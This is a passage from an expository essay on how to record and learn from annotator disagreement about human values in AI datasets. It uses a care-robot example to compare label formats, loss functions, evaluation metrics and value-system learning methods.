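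The distribution avoids this problem but doesn't record which annotator gave which answer. In the earlier example of 100 robot actions, the same four people answered "promotes" for all 50 actions that involved telling the family. If a different four had done so each time, all 50 distributions would still be 0.6 and 0.4. The first pattern suggests that four people share a settled idea of autonomy, while the second looks more like hesitation or carelessness. Researchers need to know who gave each answer to tell these patterns apart.

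Anyone who has the individual labels can calculate the distribution, and from that the majority label, the mean and the flag, but these steps can't be reversed. The labels for each conception can't be calculated from the individual labels, because ten bare answers don't show what people mean by autonomy. Researchers first have to find and name the conceptions, perhaps from annotators' reasons, and then ask people to apply each one in turn. All ten might then agree on both labels. Asking which conception each person considers the better account of autonomy would restore the six–four split. This format handles only disagreement about meaning, so it wouldn't help if some of the six had answered "demotes" because they expected the family to choose a nursing home.

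### What the fuller formats cost

A majority vote already requires several annotators, so a team that has paid for ten labels can keep them all without further annotation. But accurately estimating the share of people who give each answer takes more annotators. If six of ten people answer "demotes", the 95% confidence interval for the share in the wider population is 31% to 83%. If 60 of 100 people do, the interval is about 50% to 69%.

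ValueEval's annotators averaged 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument. At that rate, labelling 1,000 arguments would take 44 hours of work with one annotator per argument, 444 hours with ten and 4,444 hours with 100. At $15 an hour, this would cost roughly $670, $6,700 and $67,000. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, accept that data with several annotators per item usually costs more, but argue that such data is scarce mainly because researchers have made one label per item the standard.

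Learning about individuals also requires each person to label many items. If a thousand people label five items each, their labels can give a good estimate of the share who choose each label but reveal little about any one person. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for software that learns from disagreement. The competition used four datasets about texts, none of them about values. In the sarcasm dataset, 872 people gave about 37 labels each. In one of the smaller datasets, the same four people labelled all 500 items.

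One expert can set a contested flag with almost no effort, because they don't need to consult anyone. But the flag then records that expert's guess about what other people would say.

Individual labels also pose the greatest privacy risk, because an identifier links a person's answers across items. The datasets in Leonardelli and colleagues' competition include annotators' identifiers, ages and genders, and some add nationality, education or ethnicity. For Value Kaleidoscope, Sorensen and colleagues replaced workers' identifiers with scrambled codes so that nobody could trace an answer to a worker's account. In a nursing home, a code offers little protection if the record also gives the person's age and gender. The staff will probably recognise a 91-year-old woman who objects to the robot's reports, and she may answer differently if she expects them to. Even a distribution can expose people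 in a small group. If all five residents answer "demotes", publishing the share reveals each resident's answer. Researchers can reduce these risks by publishing shares only for larger groups and restricting access to the individual labels.

### Learning from shares

A model that labels items usually gives each possible label a probability. During training, a program adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the target label. If the target is a distribution, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

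H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of annotators who chose label c, q(c) is the model's probability for that label, and the sum runs over all labels. The table gives the loss, calculated with natural logarithms, for three possible answers about the robot's call.

| Model's probability for "demotes" | Loss if the target is the shares (0.6 and 0.4) | Loss if the target is the majority label |
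|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

When a model is trained on the share of annotators who chose each label, its loss is lowest when its probabilities equal those shares. If it is trained on the majority label instead, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that label, so it learns to be certain even about an item that divided annotators almost evenly.

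Singh and colleagues compared the two targets on three tasks unrelated to values: judging what follows from a text, rating politeness and sorting photographs. Models trained on shares chose the majority's answer more often on the inference task (55.3% against 51.8%) and just as often on the other two. Their predicted shares were also closer to the real ones on all three tasks, as measured by KL divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value for the real shares. Singh and colleagues report that the divergence fell by 32% on average, but in their figures it fell by 32% for photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for inference, an average of about 20%.

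A program can also learn the shares by seeing one person's label at a time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that if the program draws one annotator's label at random on each pass through the data, the expected loss equals the cross-entropy against the shares. For the robot's call, the program would train towards "demotes" on about 60% of passes and "promotes" on the rest. In the paper's experiment on photographs, this worked as well as training on the full shares.

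The same experiment suggests that a team on a small budget should keep the individual labels for each item, not just the majority label. Training on the majority label lowered accuracy only from 86.9% to 85.7%, but raised the cross-entropy against the actual share of people choosing each label from 0.51 to 0.73. Training on shares from just five labels per photograph gave a cross-entropy of 0.59, which means the model predicted people's answers better than it did with the majority label. The photographs showed things such as cats and lorries, on which people mostly agree, so the benefit for value labels could be larger or smaller.

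Users also need to know whether the resulting probability expresses doubt or the share of people who would give a particular answer. Singh and colleagues write that on an item that splits people 60–40, a model that reports 60% confidence is more valuable than one that falsely reports certainty. But a model can predict with high confidence that 60% of people will answer "demotes". A designer who reads 0.6 as doubt may look for more evidence about the call, although no further evidence would change what the four mean by autonomy.

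### Learning from individual annotators

A model can instead predict each person's label. Homayounirad and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with arguments from ValueEval. They trained a separate model for each annotator, a shared model with a separate output head for each annotator, and a single model that received the annotator's identifier along with the text. An output head is a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into labels. For ten annotators, the model with separate heads would process the description of the robot's call once and produce ten answers, while the model that receives identifiers would process it ten times, once with each annotator's identifier.

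Predictions of each person's label can also be combined to estimate the share of people who would choose each label. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the three teams that predicted these shares best all did this. The winning team gave a language model as many examples of a person's earlier labels as would fit. These examples helped a lot, while the person's age, gender and other details made almost no difference.

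Predicting individual people's labels is still hard when there are many people. On irony data labelled by 506 people, only the winning team did significantly better than always guessing the most frequent label. It got 28.9% of its predictions wrong, compared with 31.6% for that guess. Everyone in the test data was also in the training data. A new resident has no output head, and the model can't use her identifier until she has labelled some items.

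In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) tested whether other kinds of judgement can help to predict a person's value labels. Five computer science students read 50 comments that residents of a Dutch municipality had written to justify their choices about energy policy. They labelled each comment's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (SEAT), and the values it expressed. The students were told to give their own interpretations, and their agreement on values was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa 0.014).

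A language model then predicted each student's value labels. With no information about the student, its average F1 was 0.217. Adding the student's four other judgements of that comment and nine similar ones raised the average to about 0.35. The highest score for any student was 0.444, up from 0.228, for the student who knew most about value theory. Adding only one of the four kinds of judgement did not consistently improve the predictions.

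The gain may not come from information about the individual student, because a note on a comment's topic or argument could help the model understand the comment whoever wrote the note. Dobrinoiu and colleagues did not test whether one student's notes could help the model predict another student's values. If they had worked equally well, the notes would have been describing the comments rather than the students. People also have to make four extra judgements per comment for the model to predict one, so the method would mainly make sense for someone who had already made those judgements for another purpose.

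### Scoring a model without a single right answer

If the target is the share of annotators who chose each label, a model can be scored by its distance from those shares. For labels with no natural order, Leonardelli and colleagues used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. The actual shares for the robot's call are 0.6 and 0.4, so a model that predicts 0.8 and 0.2 is off by 0.2 on each label and has a distance of 0.4. Predicting the majority label with certainty gives a distance of 0.8.

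Labels with a natural order need a measure that takes account of how far apart they are. Suppose annotators can also answer "no effect", which lies between "demotes" and "promotes", and two models make these predictions:

| | Demotes | No effect | Promotes | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | – | – |
| First model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
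| Second model | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability has to move and how far. The first model's 0.4 has to move one step, from "no effect" to "promotes", while the second's has to move two. The second model therefore has the larger Wasserstein distance, although the Manhattan distance is the same for both.

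Earlier work often used cross-entropy as a score too, and it was the main measure in the 2023 competition that *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes. One drawback is that even a perfect prediction of a six–four split has a cross-entropy of 0.67, so a correct prediction on a contested item looks like a failure. The two distances avoid this problem because a perfect prediction always scores 0.

For predictions about individuals, Leonardelli and colleagues counted the share of labels that the model got wrong. If six of ten annotators chose "demotes" and four chose "promotes", a model that predicts "demotes" for everyone has an error rate of 40%. A model that predicts six "demotes" and four "promotes" but gives the four "promotes" to the wrong people has an error rate of 80%, even though its predicted shares match the actual shares exactly. The distance between shares suits someone who wants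 to know how the public would divide, while a robot serving one woman needs a model with a low error rate.

### Predicting which items will divide people

Homayounirad and colleagues tried two ways of predicting disagreement itself, using the same eight value categories and four annotators as in their comparison of agreement. In the first, they trained software directly on a yes-or-no flag that marks an argument as subjective for a value if even one annotator's label differs. In the second, they used the three models described above to predict each annotator's labels, then checked whether the predictions differed.

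| Method | F1 for finding subjective arguments |
|---|---|
| Trained directly on the flag | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Inferred from predicted individual labels | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Random guesses | 0.51 |

The inferred methods missed most of the disagreements. The best of them, which used a separate model for each annotator, found 40% of the subjective cases, and 34% of the cases it flagged were subjective. Switching to a larger language model improved the direct method from 0.70 to 0.80 but did not improve the version with annotator identifiers. Homayounirad and colleagues conclude that an identifier wasn't enough for the model to tell the annotators apart.

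Errors about individuals can partly cancel out in a share, whereas one wrong prediction among four can create or hide a disagreement. This may help explain why building shares from individual predictions worked for the best teams in the competition. Those teams also gave their models more information about each person than a code.

The comparison with chance may understate how well the inferred methods performed. Homayounirad and colleagues balanced the data for the direct methods by adding paraphrases of arguments from the rarer class, but they could not do this for the inferred methods. About 53% of the cases that random guessing flagged in the balanced test were subjective, so about half of all the cases in that test must have been. If only a quarter of the unbalanced cases were subjective, random guessing would score about 0.33 on them, and the inferred methods would be roughly as good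 as chance rather than much worse.

A bigger weakness is that a single slip triggers the flag, so the risk of a false flag grows with the number of annotators. If annotators who really agree each have a 5% chance of a slip, the share of items flagged rises from about 19% with four annotators to 40% with ten. Requiring at least two dissenters out of ten would reduce this to about 9%, but it would also ignore a lone dissenter who had a good reason. The flag also treats a three–one split and a two–two split alike. Homayounirad and colleagues accept that noise in the labels can look like subjectivity.

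A flag can still save money, and one suggested use is to decide which arguments need more annotators. A team could collect three labels for each of 1,000 arguments, then seven more for each of the 200 that the software flagged. That takes 4,400 labels and about 196 hours of work, compared with 10,000 labels and 444 hours if every argument gets ten labels. The software would miss some contested arguments, so the team should also collect extra labels for a random sample of the unflagged ones.

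### Formats that separate the questions

ValueEval's labels don't record direction, so they couldn't describe the robot's case. Sorensen and colleagues' format for Value Kaleidoscope can describe it, because each value listed for an action has its own direction ("supports", "opposes" or "either"). When the action is speeding to the hospital, a user can see that safety and well-being conflict, which a single verdict on the action would hide.

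The "either" option also allows one value to count for or against the same action, depending on context or interpretation. The model that Sorensen and colleagues trained on the dataset labels consent "either" for "Leticia kisses Marco", but changes the label to "opposes" when the description adds that Marco doesn't agree. "Either" marks a missing fact in that example, whereas for the robot's call it would mark a dispute about what autonomy is, which more facts might not settle. The label doesn't distinguish between these cases or show how many people would choose each direction.

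Researchers can work around this because the format's values are free text rather than a fixed list. They could enter "being left to decide" as opposing the call and "being able to go on living one's own life" as supporting it, giving each conception its own label. The shares would still have to come from people, because GPT-4 wrote the dataset's labels and a probability from a model trained on them is mainly an estimate of what GPT-4 would write. When Sorensen and colleagues asked 18 people whether each of 700 values, rights and duties was relevant to a situation, the share who said yes correlated only weakly with the model's relevance score (0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size).

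*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by recording separately which values people choose, how they rank them and how they interpret them. In its dataset, Re³Culture, more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answered over 6,000 questions about situations in areas such as family and work. For each question, participants selected the relevant values from a list, added any that were missing, and ranked them by importance. They then wrote a response that followed this ranking, justified it, and listed responses to avoid.

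Suppose the question is whether the robot should tell the woman's family. One participant ranks health above autonomy and writes that it should. Another ranks autonomy first and also writes that it should, because she will lose her independence if she becomes ill. The first participant may well accept that telling them reduces her autonomy, while the second thinks it protects her autonomy. Yao and colleagues describe a real case in which two participants wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore stressed accuracy, and the one from China stressed public safety and social order.

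The ranking adds information that researchers could not easily get from the written responses. A language model judged that 95% of the responses fitted the values the participants had chosen, but that only 35% clearly reflected how the participants had ranked them. Answers to a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values were also a poor substitute, predicting which of two values a participant would rank higher in a particular situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

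Participants also report separately what they personally think and what they believe their community expects. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. A scheme that doesn't specify which perspective to use could record a disagreement about autonomy between two people who agree, because one gave her own view and the other described her neighbours'.

Re³Culture has no field for whether an action promotes or demotes a value. Interpretations appear in the free-text justifications, so researchers who want to count conceptions of autonomy have to read and classify these, and they may disagree about the classifications too. Writing a justified response also takes longer than choosing a label. A quicker scheme for actions could use three short, separate questions to ask whether the action affects the value, in which direction, and what the annotator took the value to mean.

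### When one label is enough

Many users need a single answer for each item. Someone searching a parliament's speeches for appeals to security wants a list of speeches, and a psychologist comparing party manifestos needs counts. A dataset that records disagreement can still serve them, because a model trained on the share of annotators who chose each label can output the most probable one. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, such models matched the majority's answers at least as often as models trained on the majority labels.

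*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) explores how to build label shares from a small pool of annotators using extra information, such as each person's confidence. It tests the resulting single-label classifiers on items with high agreement, where the right answer is fairly certain. Confidence ratings provide more information per annotator, but they can mislead when values are contested. Ten people who each feel 60% sure that the call demotes autonomy could produce the same shares as six who are certain that it does and four who are certain that it doesn't.

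Storing a single label loses little information when almost everyone agrees. A label that 95% of people choose misrepresents one person in 20, compared with two in five for the robot's call. A single label also loses little when the scheme defines the value in detail and the users want that definition applied. A company that checks its robots against its own written policy on autonomy does not need to know what its annotators think autonomy is, as long as it doesn't present the results as the residents' view.

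Errors in majority labels can roughly cancel out in a total when different people are in the minority on different items, but they may not when the same people are repeatedly outvoted. In the example of 100 robot actions, the same four annotators lose every vote about telling the family. By majority label, 50 of the actions promote autonomy. The annotators' average count is 70, because six of them count 50 and four count 100. A team can discover this difference only from the individual labels, so it should keep them even if it publishes just one label per item.

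## Whether an acting system needs one agreed meaning for each value

A dataset can keep all ten labels for the care robot's call to the family, but the robot has to choose one action when the woman skips her medicine. To choose, it needs a grounding, the rule that gives each action a mark for each value. Most formal models let people weigh values differently but give everyone the same grounding.

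### Shared labels, different rankings

Trevor Bench-Capon built this division into value-based argumentation, which he proposed in the early 2000s. His model has a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which others, and a function that assigns a value to each argument. An *audience* is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above that of the attacking argument.

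Suppose one argument, which appeals to health, is that the robot should tell the family because the woman will otherwise fall ill. Another, which appeals to autonomy, is that it should keep quiet because the decision was hers. The two arguments attack each other, so an audience that puts health first accepts the first, and one that puts autonomy first accepts the second. The audiences disagree about what the robot should do but agree about which value each argument serves.

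The four annotators who answered "promotes" would add a third argument, also assigned to autonomy, that the robot should tell the family because otherwise she will have to leave her home. The model allows this, but the arguments for telling and for keeping quiet now attack each other on behalf of the same value, so both attacks succeed however the values are ranked. An audience that puts autonomy first is left with two defensible positions, and its ranking gives it no way to choose between them.

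In later work with Katie Atkinson, Bench-Capon attached values to actions instead of arguments. A function marks whether each transition from one state of the world to the next promotes, demotes or is neutral towards each value. The function returns only one mark per transition for each value, so a modeller who wants to include both groups of annotators has to give each group its own function or split autonomy into two values.

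### Learning the grounding and the weights

A group of researchers based mainly in Madrid wants software to learn both parts from people. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an alignment function for each value, which gives every option a number for how far it promotes or demotes that value. The grounding is the full set of these functions. A person's *value system* is her order of preference among the options once the values are combined. In the simplest version, she has a weight for each value:

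total for an option = (weight of value 1 × its score on value 1) + (weight of value 2 × its score on value 2) + …

Their example is a choice between two car routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets a total of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway, although the city route is better on the value she cares about most. Under Badea's rule, which uses only the most important value on which the options differ, she would take the city route.

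When a large gain on one value can make up for a small loss on another, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their signs. People may therefore need to agree on more than which option serves a value better. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, show this with three options:

| Option | First grounding (value 1, value 2) | Second grounding (value 1, value 2) |
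|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

Both groundings rank the options in the same order on each value. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Under the first grounding, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 explain her preferences, because they give A, B and C totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Under the second, no weights can explain them, because C's total always falls between A's and B's.

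The method in the 2026 paper on individual agents first learns the grounding from experts' comparisons of how far two options serve a single value, then learns each person's weights from that person's choices. The 2025 paper's method learns the two together because of cases like the one in the table, but gives the grounding priority. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this to sequences of actions. The methods in both papers on societies sort people into groups with similar weights but use one grounding for all the groups.

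### Why assume a shared grounding

All three papers admit that people can understand the same value differently. The paper on individual agents gives the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. The researchers offer two reasons for assuming a shared grounding anyway.

The first is that members of a society mostly agree. The 2025 paper appeals to sociologists such as Durkheim and Parsons, who held that people learn their society's values as they grow up. The later papers cite medicine as a field with settled meanings for values such as autonomy. But people brought up to respect autonomy may still apply the word to different actions, and the care robot's annotators could disagree even if they had grown up in the same town. The 2025 paper also accepts that the assumption of agreement may fail in multicultural societies.

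The second reason is to make people's weights comparable. If one resident gives autonomy a weight of 0.7 and another gives it 0.4, we can say that the first cares more about autonomy only if both weights apply to the same thing. This is a good reason to want a shared grounding, particularly for anyone who hopes to combine people's weights into a policy, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

### What the experiments measured

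The researchers' measure of *coherence* could test the assumption. Coherence is the average share of comparisons on which a proposed grounding agrees with each person's own judgement of which option serves a value better. A coherence of 1 means that the grounding agrees with everyone on every comparison.

High coherence can hide a recurring dispute. Suppose our ten people compare ten pairs of actions for autonomy and agree about nine of them. They split six to four on the tenth, which compares telling the family with giving a second reminder. A grounding that matches the majority on all ten pairs has a coherence of 0.96, which looks like near-consensus, but it goes against the same four people's judgment whenever that choice comes up.

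None of the three papers used the measure on people's own judgements. The paper on individual agents used two simulations. In one, firefighters balance professionalism against saving lives at any cost, and in the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network. The researchers wrote the true grounding into each simulation and calculated the comparisons from it. The learned groundings correctly ranked at least 98.7% of pairs of action sequences for the firefighters and all of them for the drivers. This shows that the software can recover a shared grounding from precise comparisons when one exists.

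The 2026 paper on societies simulated 15 firefighters and, in a second environment, 28 drivers. Within each group, the simulated people weighted the values differently but shared the same grounding. The new method reached a coherence of 0.95 or more on both firefighting values, but only 0.75 on comfort in the driving task. This lower score can only be the software's error, because all the simulated drivers agreed on what comfort is. In a study of people, the same score might suggest that they disagree about it.

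The 2025 paper used real choices from a Swiss survey in which 388 rail travellers each chose between two routes nine times. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explained the choices by time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort, but they didn't have the travellers' own views on which route was more comfortable. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains, and left the comparison undecided if it was better on only one of these. The learned grounding had a coherence of 1, meaning the software reproduced the researchers' definitions perfectly.

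With the values defined this way, a single set of weights for everybody matched 80.7% of the travellers' choices, and three groups with different weights matched 84.5%. One group, of about 262 travellers, cared mostly about comfort, another, of 88, about time, and the third, of 38, about cost. When the researchers dropped the definitions and fitted one model to all the choices, it matched 96.4%. They conclude that people's preferences are too complex for simple weights on easily understood values. The definitions may also have been part of the problem, unless the freer model just memorised the choices. But the result doesn't suggest that travellers disagreed about what comfort means, since a single model fitted nearly everyone.

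### The evidence from medicine

The 2026 paper on societies cites *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that medicine has a shared grounding. That paper describes a planned study and contains no results on how far medical staff agree, but the plan is close to what research on value labels most lacks. Ten doctors and nurses at a Barcelona hospital would read invented but realistic cases, each with a medical action and its effects on the patient. For each case, they would say whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Three people would judge each of the 150 cases, so the researchers could measure agreement about actions directly.

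They plan to use the answers to find a formula for each value. A program would try many formulas and prefer short ones that fit the answers well. It could fit a formula to one person's answers or to the whole group's. A group formula would give a single grounding even if the staff disagreed, so we would need the agreement figures to tell whether it describes a consensus or a compromise.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had already spent several months working out definitions with three doctors. For autonomy, they settled on three norms: patients must be informed unless they choose not to be, their wishes about treatment must be respected, and nobody may coerce or persuade them to accept or refuse a treatment. An action would promote autonomy to the extent that it meets these norms, whatever its consequences.

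The norms support the six annotators who answered "demotes". The four care about being able to go on living one's own life, which the scheme covers elsewhere. The doctors list the ability to manage daily activities, such as washing and shopping, among the facts relevant to benefit and harm. But the norms may not settle the robot's case, because it is unclear whether the family's urging the woman to take her medicine counts as persuasion, or whether a second reminder already does. The researchers leave such judgements to the patient's medical team, so two teams with the same three norms could still give the call different marks.

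### One decision, several answers

Suppose the robot can either tell the family or remind the woman a second time, and all ten annotators weight health and autonomy at 0.5 each. They agree that telling the family scores +1 on health, and that a second reminder scores +0.3 on health and +0.2 on autonomy. They disagree only about how telling the family affects autonomy, which the six score at −1 and the four at +1. The reminder's total is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25 for all ten.

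| Autonomy score used for telling | Total for telling | Total for the reminder | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the majority's label) | 0 | 0.25 | remind |
| −0.2 (the average label) | 0.40 | 0.25 | tell |
| +1 (the minority's label) | 1.00 | 0.25 | tell |

The robot reminds her if it uses the majority label and tells her family if it uses the average label, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much autonomy matters. Its choice depends on how someone combined the labels, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose.

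The average favours telling, which six of the ten people think is worse than the reminder. That isn't necessarily a mistake. On their own readings, the six prefer the reminder by 0.25, while the four prefer telling by 0.75, and averaging lets a large advantage for a few outweigh a small disadvantage for many. But the annotators never said how strongly they felt. The large advantage comes from a labelling scheme that allowed only −1, 0 or +1 for telling.

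In this example, the total for telling under averaging equals the share of people who answered "promotes". The robot therefore tells the family if that share is above 25%, whereas under majority voting the share must be above 50%. Ten labels are too few to show that the share in the wider population is above 25%, so a robot that uses the average could have acted differently if its makers had asked ten other people.

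Disagreement about the grounding doesn't always affect the choice. If everyone gave health more than about 63% of the weight, even the six would want the robot to tell the family. Designers can check for this by running the decision once with each grounding. If the robot chooses the same action every time, it doesn't need an agreed meaning of autonomy for that decision.

With the same numbers, falsely assuming consensus could mislead software that learns people's weights. Suppose the software uses the majority's grounding and observes one of the four choose to tell the family. Under that grounding, only someone who gives health at least 63% of the weight would tell them, so the software will infer that she cares much less about autonomy than about health. But telling is better on both values as she understands them, so she could give autonomy 90% of the weight and still choose it. The software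 would then be wrong about how her weights compare with other people's, although the shared grounding was supposed to make that comparison possible.

### What to do when the labels conflict

One answer is to use the affected person's own understanding of the value. The autonomy at stake is the woman's, so it seems odd to have ten strangers vote on what it means. If she thinks of autonomy as being left to decide, the robot reminds her, and if she thinks of it as being able to stay in her own home, the robot calls her daughter. This approach suits a robot that serves one person, and it requires no consensus. It is harder to apply when an action affects several people who understand the value differently, or when the value is fairness, which concerns how people are treated relative to one another. It may also be hard to find out how she understands the value, especially if she has dementia,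 and software that predicts individuals' labels is not yet accurate enough to replace asking her.

When the robot is installed, the robot or a carer could explain what it can do and ask her whether it may tell her daughter about missed medicine. The six object that the robot bypassed a decision she was entitled to make, and most of that objection disappears if she has agreed to the calls. Her answer would reveal something about her idea of autonomy, but it could also end the dispute about this action without settling what autonomy means.

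But a person who agreed in good health may feel differently a year later, and a question asked as she refuses a pill can feel like pressure. Too many questions would also make the robot a nuisance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, whose method repeatedly asks simulated people to compare actions, say it must ask fewer questions before anyone can use it in real applications. A robot with several groundings could ask only when those groundings lead to different choices.

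If nobody can ask her in time, the robot could look for an action that is acceptable on every reading. If "acceptable" means a total above zero, the reminder qualifies, at 0.25 for both groups, and telling doesn't, because its total is 0 for the six. This rule keeps the robot from doing something that a large minority would regard as a wrong, and it doesn't require estimating how many people hold each view. But it is overly cautious. On the reading held by the four, the robot gives up an action worth 1.00 for one worth 0.25, and the woman still may not take her medicine.

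The rule also lets any single reading rule out an action. If an annotator marks the reminder as −1 on autonomy, its total falls to −0.35 and it is ruled out. That mark could be a mistake, or the annotator could take the norm against persuasion strictly, so somebody still has to decide which readings should be able to rule out an action. The rule may also leave no acceptable action. Once the reminders run out, the robot has to tell the family or keep quiet. If keeping quiet gets the opposite marks to telling, its total is 0 for the six and −1 for the four, so neither action has a total above zero for both groups.

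Finally, a responsible body, such as the care provider, a regulator or a legislature, could decide what autonomy means for robots of this kind. Families would know in advance what the robot will do, inspectors could check whether it did, and people would have someone to complain to. None of this is possible if the meaning comes from averaging old labels. The body could also consider cases that no individual resident would think of, such as a relative who misuses the robot's reports.

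A body that fixes a value's meaning would still be choosing one conception among several, and its members may not be the people who live with that choice. The Barcelona norms came from three doctors, and the planned study would add more medical staff but no patients. Staff and residents can mean different things by a value, as they did by trust in Zhong and Schmiedel's interviews. The body should include residents, publish its definition and the readings it rejected, and be prepared to revise the definition.

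These approaches can work together. For the care robot, the provider could set a rule for emergencies and let each resident decide about everything else when the robot arrives. If the woman's instructions don't cover a case, the robot could give another reminder and have a carer ask her the next day. The woman, her daughter and the provider could all accept this arrangement while still disagreeing about what autonomy is.
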